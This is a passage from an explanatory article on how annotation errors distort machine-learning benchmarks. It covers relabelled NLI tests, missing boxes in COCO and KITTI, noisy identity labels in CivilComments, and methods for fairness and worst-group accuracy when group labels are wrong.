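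The researchers then scored nine models against both the old and the new labels. Under the old labels, the top two were models they had fine-tuned on data with the original kind of labels. After the correction, the first of these fell to second place and the other, DeBERTa-v3, fell from second to eighth. GPT-4, which they had not fine-tuned, rose from third to first, with its accuracy increasing from 73% to 83%. Accuracy rose for all seven language models and fell for both fine-tuned models, as one would expect if those two had learned the annotators' habits from fine-tuning.

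The correction favoured the language models to some extent, because every changed label moved towards their combined answer. Nobody checked the wrong labels that the models had agreed with. GPT-4o, which had not helped to relabel the examples, gained nearly as much as GPT-4, but the two models are related and may make similar mistakes.

### Objects that annotators left out

In object detection, a model must draw a box around every object in a picture and name it, so annotators can miss objects as well as mislabel them. For *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2026), crowdworkers re-annotated four standard datasets. Some workers marked every possible object with a point, others drew the boxes, and at least 11 people then judged what each box contained. The number of annotated objects rose by 60% in KITTI (street scenes), 40% in COCO (everyday scenes),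 and 9% and 5% in the other two datasets. Most of the errors were missing boxes, and wrong class names were rare.

The table gives the average precision of five of the six detectors they tested. This score runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a detector finds more of the annotated objects with fewer false alarms.

| Detector | COCO, original | COCO, re-annotated | KITTI, original | KITTI, re-annotated |
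|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO | 56.9 | 52.1 | 29.2 | 39.4 |
| YOLOv8-World | 44.5 | 43.8 | 19.9 | 24.4 |
| RT-DETR | 52.4 | 47.2 | 78.5 | 27.3 |
| YOLOv8 | 51.7 | 47.8 | 74.7 | 26.7 |
| Faster R-CNN | 47.1 | 43.1 | 65.3 | 26.7 |

On COCO, scores fell by up to five points and the detectors' ranking changed little. On KITTI, the scores of the three detectors trained on the dataset's own annotations fell by more than half. Grounding DINO and YOLOv8-World, which look for whatever classes a user names, improved, probably because some of their false alarms turned out to be real objects. Grounding DINO moved from fourth place to first.

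KITTI's missing boxes are only partly mistakes. The original annotators had marked some regions as "don't care", and the new workers labelled the objects there too. Counting only objects that are at least 40 pixels tall and that annotators clearly recognised reduces the number of missing boxes from 22,710 to 961. The trained detectors had therefore learned KITTI's labelling convention as much as its errors. Penquitt and colleagues also re-annotated KITTI's training images, so any detector trained on them would have had inflated scores on the original labels.

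### Hard tests collect bad labels

Researchers often make a harder test by keeping only the examples that existing models get wrong, which concentrates the label errors. Suppose 50 of 1,000 images are mislabelled and a model is right on 90% of the others. If it never repeats the annotators' mistakes, it appears to fail on 145 images, made up of the 50 mislabelled ones and 95 that it actually gets wrong. In a test made from these 145 images, 34% of the labels would be wrong, compared with 5% in the original set. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026) estimates that benchmarks derived from ImageNet have label error rates 1.7 to 5.8 times that of ImageNet.

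*Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) gives results for 598 images from ImageNet-Hard, a test of this kind. When the label that two AI judges agreed on also counted as correct, the best model's accuracy rose by 10.5 points. The ranking of the models changed much less. The new ranking had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the original, which means that about 95% of model pairs kept their order.

Errors also spread when one test reuses another's questions. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) traces how mistakes in a set of school mathematics problems carried over into later language-model tests, sometimes in many generated variants.

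### How crowdworkers define the groups in CivilComments

Worst-group accuracy depends on the labels that assign each test example to a group, as well as on the test labels themselves. In CivilComments, a dataset of toxic and harmless online comments, crowdworkers supplied both. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) describes how workers rated 1.8 million comments as "Very Toxic", "Toxic", "Hard to Say" or "Not Toxic". For 450,000 of them, workers also chose from lists to answer questions such as which genders or ethnicities the comment referred to. People can recognise "same-sex marriage" as a reference to gay people, which a program searching for identity words might miss.

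Civil Comments stores the share of workers who marked each identity as mentioned in a comment, according to *A benchmark for toxic comment classification on Civil Comments dataset* (2023). The version that later studies use, from *WILDS* (2020), converts these shares into yes-or-no labels by majority vote and does the same for toxicity. Combining eight identities with two toxicity labels gives the 16 groups, which overlap because one comment can mention several identities. Trainers can use the same annotations to decide which comments get more weight.

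A majority vote usually catches obvious mentions of an identity but often misses indirect ones. If 80% of workers would notice a reference, at least six out of ten will mark it 97% of the time, but if only 40% would notice it, this falls to 17%. The groups therefore consist mainly of comments that name an identity openly, and worst-group accuracy shows little about how a model performs on the rest.

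For *TIDE*, Klu and Sethi (2023) had at least five annotators read each of 337 CivilComments texts, pick out the words that referred to an identity and name its category. Agreement was about 0.40 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and it rose to 0.76 when a program had already highlighted likely words. The researchers had chosen comments on which their automatic tools differed, and picking out words is harder than choosing from a list, so agreement in the original dataset was probably higher than 0.40. Some of the improvement may come from workers accepting the program's suggestions. Penquitt and colleagues found that workers who saw a proposed name for a kitchen object chose that name 17 percentage points more often than workers who saw none.

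Some studies merge all the identities into a single yes-or-no attribute, as Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) note in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*. Merging makes the score less sensitive to workers who confuse one religion with another, but it can hide a model's failure on only one identity.

Errors in the toxicity labels can distort the comparison as well. Workers rated 28% of the comments that mention gay people as toxic, compared with 15% of those that mention men. If these rates were correct and workers then flipped 5% of the toxicity labels in each group at random, a perfect classifier would match 88% of the toxic labels on comments that mention gay people and 77% of those on comments that mention men, because false toxic labels make up a larger share of the toxic labels where real toxicity is rarer. *Quantifying and mitigating the impact of label errors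 on model disparity metrics* (2023) warns that errors in test labels make any such fairness audit unreliable.

Borkan and colleagues partly avoided these problems with a second test set of 77,000 sentences. A program built them from templates, so the identity mentioned in each sentence and its toxicity were known in advance. The researchers tested an early version of the Perspective API, a public toxicity classifier, on these sentences. A harmless sentence with the word "homosexual" got a higher toxicity score than a toxic sentence without it 57% of the time. In a later version, this happened 9% of the time. The template sentences are much simpler than real comments, and the researchers found more bias in the real ones.

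### A gap that looks half as large

Wrong group marks usually make a model look fairer than it is. Suppose that a model is right on 95% of the majority and 60% of the minority, and that half of the test examples marked as minority really belong to the majority. This can happen when only 5% of the marks are wrong, if the minority is about 5% of the data. The measured minority accuracy is then

$$0.5 \times 60\% + 0.5 \times 95\% = 77.5\%.$$

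The true gap between the groups is 35 points, but the measured gap is 17.5. If a share $f$ of the examples marked as minority actually belongs to the majority, the measured gap is about $1-f$ times the true gap, as long as those examples are typical of the majority and few minority examples are left unmarked.

An expert who checks a sample of the marked examples can estimate $f$, and the team can then undo the mixing:

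$$\text{true minority accuracy} = \frac{\text{measured accuracy} - f \times \text{majority accuracy}}{1-f}.$$

If the expert finds that 100 of 200 marked examples are false, $f$ is 50%, plus or minus about seven points. The corrected minority accuracy is 60%, with a range of 54% to 64% from the uncertainty in $f$ alone. The correction fails if workers mostly mismark borderline cases, such as a bird at the edge of a lake, because the model's accuracy on those may differ from its accuracy on the rest of the majority.

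### Fairness rules on unreliable groups

A developer may also require a model to meet a fairness rule, for example that its error rate in each group must stay below some limit. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Optimization for Fairness with Noisy Protected Groups*, worked out how badly a model can break such a rule on the true groups when it satisfies the rule on the marked ones. Let $p_j$ be the distribution of examples in true group $j$ and $\hat{p}_j$ the distribution in the group marked $j$. Their total variation distance is the share of probability that has to move to turn one into the other. If the distance is at most $\gamma_j$ and the rule concerns a rate between 0 and 1, then

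$$\text{violation on true group } j \leq \gamma_j.$$

When half the examples marked as belonging to the minority group don't belong to it, $\gamma_j$ can be as large as 0.5. A model that exactly meets a 50% limit on errors in the marked group could then be wrong on every real member and right on everyone else.

Someone has to estimate $\gamma_j$. Wang and colleagues prove that it is no larger than the share of true members whom annotators marked wrongly, if the marked group is the same size as the true one. A partial shuffle meets that condition, but random flips of a rare attribute do not. Suppose annotators flip 5% of the group labels at random, and as a result half of the marked group are not true members. The annotators have still missed only 5% of the true members, so a requester who took 5% as $\gamma_j$ would greatly underestimate the possible harm.

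The paper offers two remedies. The first is a form of robust training that requires the model to satisfy the rule on every distribution within distance $\gamma_j$ of the marked group. The true group is one of these distributions, so the model is certain to satisfy the rule there too. The method is conservative because it also enforces the rule on many groups that could not exist.

The second remedy uses a small extra dataset that records both the true group and the marked one. The trainer uses it to learn how often an example marked $k$ belongs to group $j$. The trainer doesn't know which examples these are, so the rule must hold for every assignment of group probabilities to examples that matches the known frequencies. The marks can describe a different attribute from the true groups, such as a person's country in place of the language spoken at home.

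To compare the two remedies, suppose that a model is right on 80 of 100 comments that workers marked as mentioning some identity, and that checks show only 60% of such marks are correct. If workers missed no real mentions, the 60 comments that do mention the identity could include all 20 of the model's errors, so its true accuracy on them is at least 40 out of 60, or 67%. The second remedy uses that figure as the worst case. The first, with $\gamma_j$ = 0.4, allows for an accuracy as low as 40%.

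In two case studies, models trained with either remedy satisfied the rule on the true groups on average, while a model trained on the noisy groups alone did not.

### Choosing settings with wrong group marks

Even methods that train without attribute annotations, such as *Just Train Twice*, choose their settings by worst-group accuracy on an annotated validation set. Errors in those annotations favour the wrong settings. Take two versions of a model when half of the marked minority is false:

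| | Minority accuracy | Majority accuracy | Measured minority accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 70% | 97% | 83.5% |
| Version B | 76% | 90% | 83.0% |

The trainer would pick version A, although version B is six points better on the real minority. This problem is systematic because robust training usually gives up some majority accuracy to gain minority accuracy, and when the group labels are wrong, the loss counts as heavily as the gain. *Efficient Bias Mitigation Without Privileged Information* (2024) describes what happens with no group labels. If the validation set has the same spurious correlation as the training set, a model that exploits the correlation scores well, and a trainer who stops at the highest score will keep that model.

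Small groups also make validation scores depend partly on luck. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes a validation set with only two minority examples, where a long search for good settings can find a model that gets both right by chance. If 20 candidate models each have an even chance of getting each minority example right, about five will get both right.

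Stromberg and colleagues chose their settings using correct group labels, so a project that relies on one crowd for all its labels would probably lose more accuracy than they measured.

Repairing a validation set can take little expert time, because experts need to check only the examples labeled as having the rare attribute. If 5% of 1,000 examples have the attribute and 5% of the attribute labels are flipped, experts would check about 95 examples. Removing the half that are labeled wrongly leaves about 47 of the 50 real members. The experts who reviewed ImageNet labels for Northcutt and colleagues took 67 seconds per image, and at that speed the check would take less than two hours.

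### Where careful annotation pays most

Qiao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Group-Robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions*, use a small set of examples with known groups, called the target set, to decide how much every other example should count:

1. Train a network in the ordinary way on about 90% of the training data.
2. Retrain only its last layer on the held-out 10%, with equal weights at first.
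3. Estimate how a little more weight on each held-out example would change the loss on each group of the target set.
4. Raise the weights of examples that would help the groups with high losses, lower the weights of those that would hurt them, and retrain the last layer.
5. Repeat the third and fourth steps, and keep the version that does best on a separate validation set.

The estimate in the third step is

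$$-\nabla L_{\text{target}}^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell_i,$$

where $\nabla \ell_i$ is the direction in which example $i$ pushes the last layer's parameters to change its loss, $\nabla L_{\text{target}}$ is the same for a group in the target set, and $H$ describes the curvature of the training loss. A negative value means that more weight on the example would lower the group's loss. A landbird with the false label "waterbird" tends to pull the model away from the correct answers in the target set, so it loses weight.

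Across the four standard datasets, the method's worst-group accuracy averaged 82.5%, compared with 82.0% for group DRO with every training example annotated. Qiao and colleagues then flipped up to 40% of the class labels in the held-out data and left the target and validation sets clean. Worst-group accuracy fell only slightly, and in Waterbirds almost all of the mislabelled minority examples received weights near zero. They conclude that a team with a limited budget should put more effort into the quality of the target set.

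The experiment supports the part of that advice about the other data, at least for random flips. It didn't test errors in the target set, which was clean in every run. Those errors would probably do a lot of harm, since a few hundred target examples set the weights of all the others, and a mistake that annotators repeat there would lead the method to favour training examples with the same mistake. The validation set needs equal care. It also has to be separate from the target set, because Qiao and colleagues found that the method overfits when one set is used for both.
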